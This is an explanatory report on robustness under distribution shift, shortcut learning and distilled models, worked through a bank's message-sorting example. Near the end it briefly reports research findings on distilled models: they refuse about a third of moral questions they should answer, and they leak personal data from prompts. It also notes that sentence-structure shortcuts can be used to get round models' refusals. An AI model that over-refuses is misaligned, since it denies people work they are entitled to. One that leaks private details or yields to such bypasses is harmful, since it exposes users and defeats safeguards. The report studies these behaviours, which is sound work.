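Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score on a reference test. When models are trained on different data, the choice of reference test can determine which ones appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP-type models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group scored poorly on the test that matched the other's training data, which lowered its predicted accuracy under shift.

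Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from both reference tests at once:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(a₁) + w₂ · logit(a₂) + b

where a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, and the regression supplies w₁, w₂ and b. For CLIP-type models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, the average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference. With both references it was 0.00. The new prediction was also much more accurate. For the test set of paintings and sculptures, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

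Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but keep ImageNet as their reference because they want to know what happens when data shifts away from ImageNet in particular. The two groups agree on the accuracies but disagree about what the comparison should control for. CLIP-type models do handle sketches better than ImageNet models. According to Shi and colleagues, this is because sketches are less foreign to the CLIP-type models' training data, not because these models cope better with foreign data in general.

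The bank's calculation has the same weakness. The teacher never trained on the app inbox, so 92% is not an in-distribution score for it, and its +10.4 may be partly due to a prediction that was too low. The bank can't apply the correction, because it requires a test set drawn from the teacher's training data, which the makers of commercial models rarely disclose. The 88% and 78% on the acquired customers' messages still stand, but this weakness means the bank shouldn't expect the teacher to lead by as much on the next unfamiliar source.

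Researchers disagree about how much of CLIP's performance comes from having seen the test images in training. Wang and colleagues attribute its robustness to natural shifts at least partly to overlap between its training data and the test sets, and found that it did worse than comparable ImageNet models on synthetic shifts such as added noise. Radford and colleagues had earlier searched for duplicates across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Duplicates therefore seem to explain little of CLIP's accuracy, but this search would not detect a general familiarity with sketches or paintings.

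### Shortcuts and gaps in general models

General models also learn shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a test of CLIP on pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. The birds were the same, so the background caused the difference.

The evidence is less clear from CounterAnimal, a dataset made in 2024 to expose such weaknesses in CLIP-type models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as containing photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual surroundings and some elsewhere, such as a polar bear on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that every CLIP model it examined was more than 5 points less accurate on the photographs with unusual surroundings. But for some models the gap hardly changed when a masking method removed the influence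 of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar species. Photographs taken in different places differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to identify the cause.

A narrow classifier trained on the task isn't necessarily safer. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted misleading correlations better than linear classifiers but performed much worse when a category's name was ambiguous, as with "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. A prompted teacher at the bank could struggle similarly with a class called "charges", which might mean fees or card payments. A student trained on labelled messages learns which meaning the bank uses.

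General models can also fail because their training data contained almost nothing like the task. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a simple statistical classifier trained on raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of models and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few inputs are unfamiliar.

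In 2025, Jeon and colleagues found larger failures in general models from 2023 and 2024. They used iWildCam, the wildlife photographs mentioned above, where the test pictures come from cameras not in the training set. GPT-4o had the best zero-shot score, 51.8%. ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on iWildCam, scored 59.5%. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters that can answer questions about pictures, scored 4.6% zero-shot and 91.1% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore improved LLaVA-1.5 on unfamiliar cameras, the opposite of its effect on CLIP with sketches.

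Fine-tuning helps under shift when the general model can't yet do the task, but can hurt when it already does the task well. Even when it helps, a large gain isn't guaranteed, since InstructBLIP, another open model, improved only from 1.9% to 12.1% on the same photographs.

The ranking on iWildCam also depended on which large model was compared. ResNet-18 beat prompted GPT-4o but trailed fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 by more than 30 points.

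### Small trained models against large prompted ones in language

Early evidence on language models was mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained language models lost less accuracy under shift than older designs did. They also warned that distillation can harm robustness, based on tests that included DistilBERT, though DistilBERT's smaller size could be the cause instead. Radford and colleagues noted that another 2020 study, on question answering, had found little evidence of effective robustness in language models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), pretraining has generally helped, but language models remain vulnerable to many shifts they meet in use, including very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

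Many later papers report that small fine-tuned models beat large prompted ones, but most of these wins are on in-distribution data. In *Small or Large?*, Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025) used macro-F1 to compare the two on pathology reports from the British Columbia cancer registry. The small models had 108 to 345 million parameters, and the large one, Mistral NeMo, had 12 billion.

| Task | Training reports | Small models, fine-tuned | Mistral NeMo, prompted |
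|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tumour reportable? | 40,000 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.76 |
| Which of 19 tumour groups? | 16,000 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.54 |
| Which of 6 leukaemia types? | 1,000 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.65 |

On the leukaemia task, two of the three fine-tuned models scored below Mistral NeMo, although Gondara and colleagues say the fine-tuned models consistently won. Further pretraining on a million of the registry's own reports raised the best small model's score on that task from 0.78 to 0.89. All the test reports came from the same registry as the training reports, so the study doesn't show how either kind of model would do on another province's reports. It also didn't fine-tune Mistral NeMo, so the fine-tuned models' advantage may come entirely from task training.

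*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for political scientists. Its small fine-tuned classifiers beat much larger commercial models, and it advises that paying for a large model is no substitute for fine-tuning. This is reasonable advice for a researcher labeling a fixed archive, but anyone running a service that will receive messages from new customers also needs test results on shifted data.

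In such tests, the ranking can reverse. On BOSS, a 2023 benchmark that pairs datasets from different sources for the same language task, small fine-tuned models did better on data from the training source, while large models given examples in their prompts did better on data from the other sources. This matches the pattern in the bank's results, though the large models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones.

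A model can do well on in-distribution data and still fail severely under shift. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of about BERT's size, to recognise machine-written text. On data from the training source, it matched or beat specialised detectors. On unfamiliar subjects, its AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, was still good. But a working detector needs a cut-off score above which it labels a text as machine-written, and at a usable cut-off RoBERTa mislabelled most human-written texts from unfamiliar subjects. The bank should therefore measure accuracy under shift with the thresholds it will use. Training on several sources at once helped, but accuracy on a new source stayed far below accuracy on familiar ones.

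*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) helps to separate the effect of model size from that of task training. It tested two Qwen3 models on choosing the right option from a list under several kinds of shift. Fine-tuning raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy under shift from 57.5% to 64.2%, but made no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model, which stayed at about 80%. Without fine-tuning, the larger model was still about 16 points more accurate than the fine-tuned smaller one.

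The smaller model was also more fragile. Adding a wrong option that closely resembled the right one lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 59.3%, and the larger model's from 91.1% to 89.7%. Comparing odds allows for their different starting points. The smaller model's odds of being right fell by 47% and the larger one's by 15%, so lower initial accuracy does not fully explain the smaller model's bigger drop. For the bank, this suggests testing a student of several billion parameters before giving up on replacing the teacher.

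## Finding the shortcuts a student has learned

The student's score of 78% on the acquired customers' messages doesn't show why it made errors. One possible cause is a shortcut, such as relying on the order number that marked refund requests in the parcel company's training data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a simple example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on similar pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

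Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### How HANS exposes a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to find shortcuts in models trained on MNLI. MNLI labels a pair of sentences "entailment" when the second follows from the first. They counted the training pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first, and found that 2,158 were labeled "entailment" and only 261 had a different label. A model that ignored word order and always answered "entailment" would be right on 89% of these pairs.

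HANS includes pairs for which that rule gives the wrong answer:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates, and entailment is the correct answer for half of them. They tested BERT and three older models, which all answered "entailment" almost every time. The models were therefore nearly perfect on that half and mostly below 10% accuracy on the other. BERT got every pair wrong in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

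Scoring the two halves separately identifies the shortcut, because an overall score of about 50% could also come from random guessing. People find the pairs hard too, but their errors are spread almost evenly across the halves. Crowd workers scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, since BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tests. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% more data, BERT did very well on HANS. But the added data could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, they left out passive pairs like the table's first row and kept those like its second row. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "not entailment".

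### Testing the bank's student

Suppose the bank's app has a form for disputed payments that inserts a transaction reference. The student may have learned to send any message with a reference to that class. To find out, staff take 300 messages from the other 19 classes, add a reference to each, and check that the right class hasn't changed. A customer who has lost a card still needs the lost-card team, whether or not the message quotes a transaction. The bank then runs all four models from the earlier comparison on both versions. With invented numbers:

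| Model | Right without a reference | Right with a reference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher as prompted | 92% | 91% | 1 point |
| Teacher fine-tuned on labels | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Small model trained on labels | 94% | 75% | 19 points |
| Student | 94% | 74% | 20 points |

Here narrow training adds 7 points to the drop, small size adds 11 and distillation adds 1. The student has learned the shortcut, but so has the small model trained without a teacher. Changing the distillation method would therefore be a poor first remedy. It would be better to add training messages for every class, including disputed payments, that quote references. If none of the added messages were disputes, the student might learn that a reference rules out a dispute, much as BERT did with passives.

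The bank should also try adding something harmless, such as a date. If that lowers accuracy just as much, the student is reacting to unusual text in general and not to references.

This method depends on guessing the right shortcut. The 140 shifted messages that the teacher got right and the student got wrong are a good place to look for candidates. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code to detect it. *UNMASK* then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a particular label. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and *UNMASK* measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

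The editing step matters because a classifier may not use every pattern in its training data. In MNLI, "never" often appears in examples labelled as contradictions, but this alone doesn't show that a model relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts in BERT, but only six in RoBERTa. The bank therefore has to test the student directly, because a list of the teacher's shortcuts could include some that the student doesn't use and miss others that it does.

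The bank could also split its existing test data into easy and hard cases. Researchers usually do this for MNLI by training a crude model on only the second sentence of each pair. The pairs it gets right are easy, because something in the second sentence gives the answer away, and the rest are hard. The bank could train a similar model on only a message's length, its source and whether it contains a reference. Most models will do worse on the hard messages, so the useful comparison is whether the student's accuracy falls further than the teacher's.

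A general test on shifted data can't replace these checks. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on other datasets and by their reliance on known shortcuts. The two rankings were similar for many datasets, but for a poorly chosen one, the accuracy ranking was unrelated to shortcut reliance. Different question-answering datasets often contained the same kinds of shortcut. Similarly, if the acquired bank's customers also used a form that inserts references, the shortcut would still work on their messages.

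### BERT and its smaller versions

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared BERT with two distilled students, DistilBERT and MiniLM. They also tested two models of the students' size that had no teacher. One kept only BERT's first six layers, and the other had six layers pretrained from scratch. They fine-tuned all five models on each task in the same way and averaged the results of three training runs.

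To compare models with different accuracies, they defined relative bias. If a is a model's accuracy on ordinary test data and s its accuracy on the shortcut test, then

relative bias = [(a − s) / a for the small model] ÷ [(a − s) / a for BERT]

A ratio above 1 means the small model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT does. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% on MNLI to 59.8% on HANS, a relative loss of 24.4 / 84.2, or 0.290. DistilBERT's fell from 82.3% to 51.2%, a relative loss of 31.1 / 82.3, or 0.378. Dividing DistilBERT's loss by BERT's gives about 1.30. Du and colleagues report 1.289, perhaps because they averaged the training runs differently.

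| Model | Distilled | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias, MNLI | Relative bias, FEVER | Relative bias, QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | Yes | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| BERT's first six layers | No | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
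| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | No | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

FEVER tests whether a model can tell if evidence supports a claim, but the wording of many claims reveals the answer. On two test sets that remove this advantage, BERT scored 58.9% and 64.5%, and DistilBERT scored 51.9% and 60.4%. QQP tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. On its shortcut tests, which use pairs with very similar words, the models were almost equal, with BERT scoring 48.9% and 34.7% and DistilBERT 48.1% and 34.6%.

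On QQP, BERT was already wrong more often than right with only two possible answers, so its students had little robustness to lose, and the result doesn't show that distillation preserved it. Similarly, always answering "entailment" on HANS gives 50%, so even a model with BERT's MNLI score that relied entirely on the shortcut would have a relative bias of only 1.40. BERT scored 9.8 points above that 50% and DistilBERT 1.2 points above, so the student lost almost nine-tenths of BERT's small advantage.

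Most of the loss also occurred without distillation. The two undistilled small models had an average relative bias of 1.14, against 1.16 for the two students. Du and colleagues argue that compression plays a significant role beyond size, because the six-layer model pretrained from scratch was less biased than either student. That model did better on FEVER, scoring 54.7% and 62.6%, but it was only about one point ahead on HANS, where scores can vary a great deal between training runs of the same model. Small size therefore explains most of the difference from BERT, though the models' pretraining also differed.

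The study offers less evidence about task-specific distillation, because DistilBERT and MiniLM learned MNLI from human labels alone. In a further experiment, Du and colleagues fine-tuned MiniLM with soft labels from a BERT trained on the task. This helped slightly, raising MiniLM's HANS score from 51.4% to 53.7% and lowering its average relative bias from 1.162 to 1.103. Their own remedy, which softens the teacher's probabilities most on easy training examples, raised the HANS score to 57.8%.

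MiniLM scored 83.1% on MNLI overall, with 90.9% on the easy pairs and 73.2% on the hard ones. Du and colleagues made other small models by pruning BERT, which means removing the weights closest to zero. The gap between easy and hard pairs was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed.

### Later comparisons with a same-size control

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, ran the comparison on a larger scale, with language and image models of up to five sizes. They trained small models with and without a teacher, in the ordinary way and with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. On tests where the shortcut fails, teachers and distilled students differed by an average of 7.3 points, while undistilled and distilled models of the same size differed by an average of 0.7.

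Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation undermines robustness, but much of their evidence compares students with larger teachers. They also describe undistilled models as less biased because the gap between their scores on familiar and unfamiliar data is smaller. But distillation widened that gap mainly by raising accuracy on familiar data, and accuracy on the shortcut tests hardly changed.

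Distillation has little effect on average, but some of its effects are larger. On the language tasks, it changed accuracy on the shortcut tests by no more than about a point in either direction. On images, the smallest students taught by one size of teacher did 7.5 points worse than undistilled models. A more capable teacher didn't reliably help. The bank's own same-size control is therefore still worth training.

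Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, measured how much classifiers relied on a shortcut of known strength. The classifiers had to identify which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belonged to. Abbasi added a hint to each training example that, when correct, narrowed the choice to about 13 services. Reliance on the hint is the model's macro-F1 with a correct hint minus its macro-F1 with a wrong one.

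| How often the training hint was reliable | Teacher, 2.3 million parameters | Small model without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

The two small models, one distilled and one not, each had about 101,000 parameters. When the hint was sometimes wrong, both relied on it almost twice as much as the teacher did. When the hint was always correct, all three models relied on it heavily. Before running the test, Abbasi predicted that distillation would increase reliance on the hint, but the results didn't support this.

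Abbasi also distilled teachers that relied on the hint into students that never received it. These students were no less accurate than students of a teacher trained without a useful hint, but slightly more overconfident.

### Students that learn shortcuts their teachers ignore

When a bank distils a general model, the transfer set may contain a shortcut that the teacher never learned. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) studied this situation in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. Their teachers recognised all 1,000 ImageNet categories, while their students only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. The researchers added a handwritten digit to one corner of some training pictures, using a different digit for each kind of bird (0 for a spoonbill, 1 for a flamingo and so on). The test pictures had random digits.

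The table below gives accuracy on the test pictures for students trained to match only the teacher's outputs. Guessing would give 20%.

| Teacher and student | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half the pictures | Student, digits on all pictures | Teacher, digits on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and a smaller version | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 97.2% |
| WideResNet101 and a MobileNet | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 98.4% |
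| ViT-B/16 and an EfficientFormer | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% | 99.6% |

The teachers ignored the digits, but their students still learned to use them. A teacher that correctly recognises a flamingo gives "flamingo" a high probability, and a student can reproduce that answer by reading the digit 1. The teacher's soft labels show how it ranks the five birds but not which part of the picture it used.

A distillation method that also matched the teacher's internal activations did better, keeping 58% to 86% accuracy when every picture had a digit. Chormai and colleagues didn't train small models on labels alone, so the experiment can't show whether soft labels made the problem better or worse. It does show that a student needs its own test for shortcuts, even if the teacher has been tested.

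Real shortcuts are usually less reliable than a digit on every picture. In the training set of Waterbirds, a widely used test, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can usually get the right answer from the background. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) reports accuracy for each combination of bird and background. With ordinary training, a model was right on 98.2% of pictures with the most common combination but only 33.8% of those with the rarest, which made up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

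Average accuracy on familiar pictures would hide that failure. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), every student in one family of distilled models scored at least 94.9% on familiar Waterbirds pictures, and a better distillation method helped more on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination a model handles worst. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that this figure could drop by up to 10% when a student learned from several teachers at once. The bank could likewise report accuracy separately for disputes with and without a reference, and for other messages with and without one.

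### Examples that small models lose

Some failures occur on rare or difficult cases, with no obvious shortcut to explain them. Du and colleagues cite two studies of image models by Sara Hooker and others. The 2019 study found that compressed models do badly on a particular subset of images, and the 2020 study found that compression amplifies bias against some demographic groups. Both studies concern methods such as pruning, so they don't show that distillation has the same effects.

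*Teacher's pet* (2021) found that distillation raised average accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 points compared with training on labels. But it lowered the average over the classes with the lowest accuracy, up to about 40 of the 1,000.

With only 20 classes, the bank can check each one. It should also read the messages that only the teacher gets right and compare them with those only the student gets right. If the first group contains many complaints about joint accounts, or many messages from people writing in a second language, the bank has found a weakness in the student, even if it can't identify a single feature that causes it.

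### Shortcuts in larger models

Larger models still learn shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, scored about 92% on MNLI and 70.6% on HANS. On HANS, it was right on 98.9% of the pairs where entailment was correct and 42.3% of the others. That is better than BERT, but most of its errors are still the ones the shortcut would produce. The model is far weaker than the best current ones, so the gap may be a different size in a teacher chosen today.

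*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that large language models also relied on associations between sentence structure and subject area, and that these associations could be used to get around the models' refusals. The study didn't include reasoning models. Evidence on background shortcuts in large image models is mixed, as the disagreement over CounterAnimal showed.

A teacher that labels the transfer set can pass on its shortcuts to the student. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the shortcuts easiest to identify in a teacher's training data did the most harm, and recommended removing those first. A bank that uses a commercial teacher can't clean that model's training data, but it can have staff label the edited messages. A shortcut that both models share will then still show up as an error.

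## Testing distilled language models outside the tasks they were trained on

Suppose the bank also distils a student that writes replies to customers. The sorter could only choose one of 20 classes, so the worst it could do with an odd message was send it to the wrong team. The reply writer can produce any text, so it might invent an interest rate, repeat another customer's address or give bad advice about tax. Testers also have no fixed list of answers to score its replies against.

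The reply writer also starts from a pretrained model that can summarise, translate, add up and follow instructions. Training it on bank replies could weaken any of these abilities, and customers may need some of them. One might ask for an answer in Polish, and another might paste in three fees and ask for the total. If the student fails and the teacher succeeds, the student may have lost the ability in training or may never have had it. The bank has to test the student's starting model as well to find out which.

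### Strong in mathematics, weak on symbolic constraints

DeepSeek released its R1-Distill models, the Qwen and Llama students described earlier, in January 2025. Most of the R1 samples they trained on were worked solutions to reasoning problems. R1 had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the correct ones, while the students only imitated R1's finished text. They are far behind today's models, but several research groups have tested them on tasks very different from those in R1's samples.

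On the kinds of problem that R1's training emphasised, the students did well. *DeepDistill* (2025) gives these scores:

| Test | R1 | Distilled Qwen, 32B | Distilled Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a less familiar task, which is to write a logical formula describing the inputs that make a program do the most work. For one version of the sorting program QuickSort, the worst case for three numbers is a list that is already in order, so the formula requires the first number to be at most the second and the second at most the third. The model sees the formulas for several small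 inputs and has to write the one for a larger input. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the correct one, so it can be worded differently and still count as correct. The benchmark has 671 problems from 20 Java programs, and each model attempted every problem three times.

| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-distilled Qwen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23.2% | 17.1% | −6.1 points |
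| 14B | 46.6% | 36.1% | −10.5 points |
| 32B | 69.9% | 50.8% | −19.1 points |

Koh and colleagues suggest that R1's training gave little weight to long formulas with strict syntax, so its samples taught the students nothing useful about them. That is plausible, but they didn't test R1. If R1 is also bad at the task, the students may have copied its weakness; otherwise, the choice of samples is a likelier cause. The students' long reasoning could also contribute. They note that a model can use up its output limit on reasoning before it finishes the formula.

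DeepSeek built the 14B and 32B students from the base versions of Qwen2.5, which hadn't gone through instruction tuning, and the 7B student from a version specialised in mathematics. The table therefore compares the students with related models that were trained differently, not with the models they started from. Some of the 19-point gap at 32B may be skill that instruction tuning added to the Instruct model rather than skill that distillation removed from the student.

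### Comparing a student with its own starting model

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did test the starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected worked answers to a set of mathematics questions from the larger Qwen3-32B, kept only those with the right final answer, and trained one copy of the 14B model on them. They trained another copy on the same questions by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no teacher.

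| Test | Starting model | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

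The distilled model was trained only on mathematics, and its gains carried over to science questions but not to programming. The most worrying result for a reply writer is its 27-point loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as keeping an answer under a certain length.

HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. The model's score of 2.3% probably means that it rarely answered in the form the scoring program expected. Such answers would still break a service that passes the model's output to other software, but a clearer prompt might fix them, whereas lost knowledge would need retraining.

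Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning in more than 20 published reasoning models, and *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that imitation harmed performance outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning did. But the controlled experiment had no model trained on solutions written by people, so we can't tell whether its results come from learning from a teacher or from imitating fixed text of any kind.

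*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on worked answers first improved reasoning on unfamiliar problems and then made it worse. Reinforcement learning afterwards mostly restored the ability lost later in fine-tuning. A developer who saves copies of the student during training and tests each one on unfamiliar tasks may find that an earlier copy performs better on them than the final one.

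Some students improve on unfamiliar tests. In *Probing to Refine*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to teach two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, and tested them on four datasets kept out of training. An ordinary distillation method raised Qwen2.5's average from 73.9% before distillation to 76.5%, and Gemma's from 48.8% to 53.6%. But Qwen2.5 fell from 90.9% to 86.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, even though GSM8K was in its training mix.

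The four datasets were closely related to the training tasks. In one, the model was given the answer to an arithmetic problem and had to find a starting number. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly change the form of a question rather than its subject.

They also say that distillation worsens the limits on how well language models generalise. They base this on comparing the teacher with smaller distilled models on ordinary test questions and on rewritten ones. A rewritten question might ask what would follow if most of the passengers had survived a crash instead of all of them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of model size, and the teacher helped to write the new questions, which may have favoured it. The scores from before and after distillation are better evidence of its effect, and they suggest the opposite.

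### Reasoning without the teacher's sense of difficulty

Many of these students write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether R1's students write more reasoning for harder questions, as R1 does. They tested 14 models: R1, the related DeepSeek-V3, six R1 students and six Instruct models of the same sizes. The problems came from six tasks, ranging from arithmetic to everyday judgements about cause and effect. Earlier researchers had measured how long people took on these tasks.

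The correlation between the length of each model's reasoning (on a logarithmic scale) and people's response times averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the Instruct models and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they wrote more on some questions and less on others. They were still more accurate than the Instruct models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%, while R1 scored 97.2%.

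Only the 70B student started from an Instruct model, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they describe the students as having fallen below their own state before distillation. A bank doesn't need a model that slows down on the same questions people do, but it might send a question to staff whenever the teacher's reasoning runs unusually long. That rule could stop working when the student replaces the teacher.

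Distillation can also remove reasoning that a model needs. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one model, the 7B R1 student, as both teacher and student, which rules out differences in size or model family as explanations. As teacher, the model sometimes received the correct solution to a problem before writing its answer.

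They made two training sets, each with 800 correct answers. Answers written without the solution were about 12,000 tokens long, and those written with it about 2,000. In a separate sample, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times per answer without the solution and 9 times with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each set:

| Test | Before | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution |
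|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

A teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need to check its steps or consider alternatives. The student learns to write in the same confident way, even though it isn't given the solution.

The second set of answers was also much shorter, so the missing steps, rather than the missing doubt, could have lowered accuracy. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation, and the answers again got shorter. An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), told models to answer without expressing doubt and then trained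 them on 800 of their own correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. Suppressing doubt is clearly associated with worse reasoning, but none of these experiments held answer length fixed.

This problem is easy to miss when the task is narrow. An on-policy version of self-distillation did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a chemistry dataset, with shorter answers, but the dataset's 2,400 questions are of only six types, and the test questions are of the same six types. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics questions, the smaller sets brought quick gains on the training questions and the biggest losses on unfamiliar ones. A bank could make the same mistake by letting the teacher read a customer's full file while it writes the training replies, if the student will see only the customer's message. The student would learn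 to sound sure of facts it can't look up, and a test set of replies written the same way might not reveal this.

### Bias, privacy and refusals

Accuracy can rise while other behaviour changes. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with Instruct models of the same sizes. These are their averages for the distilled ones:

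| Behaviour | Instruct | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers under ordinary instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private data leaked, no examples in the prompt | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of disclosing | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Moral questions refused under ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
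| Questions about events after the training data declined | 24.5% | 8.2% |

In the privacy tests, the prompt contained personal details such as email addresses and card numbers, and the model was then asked for them. The distilled models leaked less in every version of the test, but without examples to guide them they still revealed the details four times out of five.

The distilled models refused almost a third of moral questions that they should have answered, but they were less likely to decline questions about events they couldn't have known about. A single refusal rate would hide both changes because they go in opposite directions.

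Kini and colleagues suggest that the students may have picked up stereotypes from their teachers, but they didn't test the teachers, so the stereotyping could equally be a side effect of the training.

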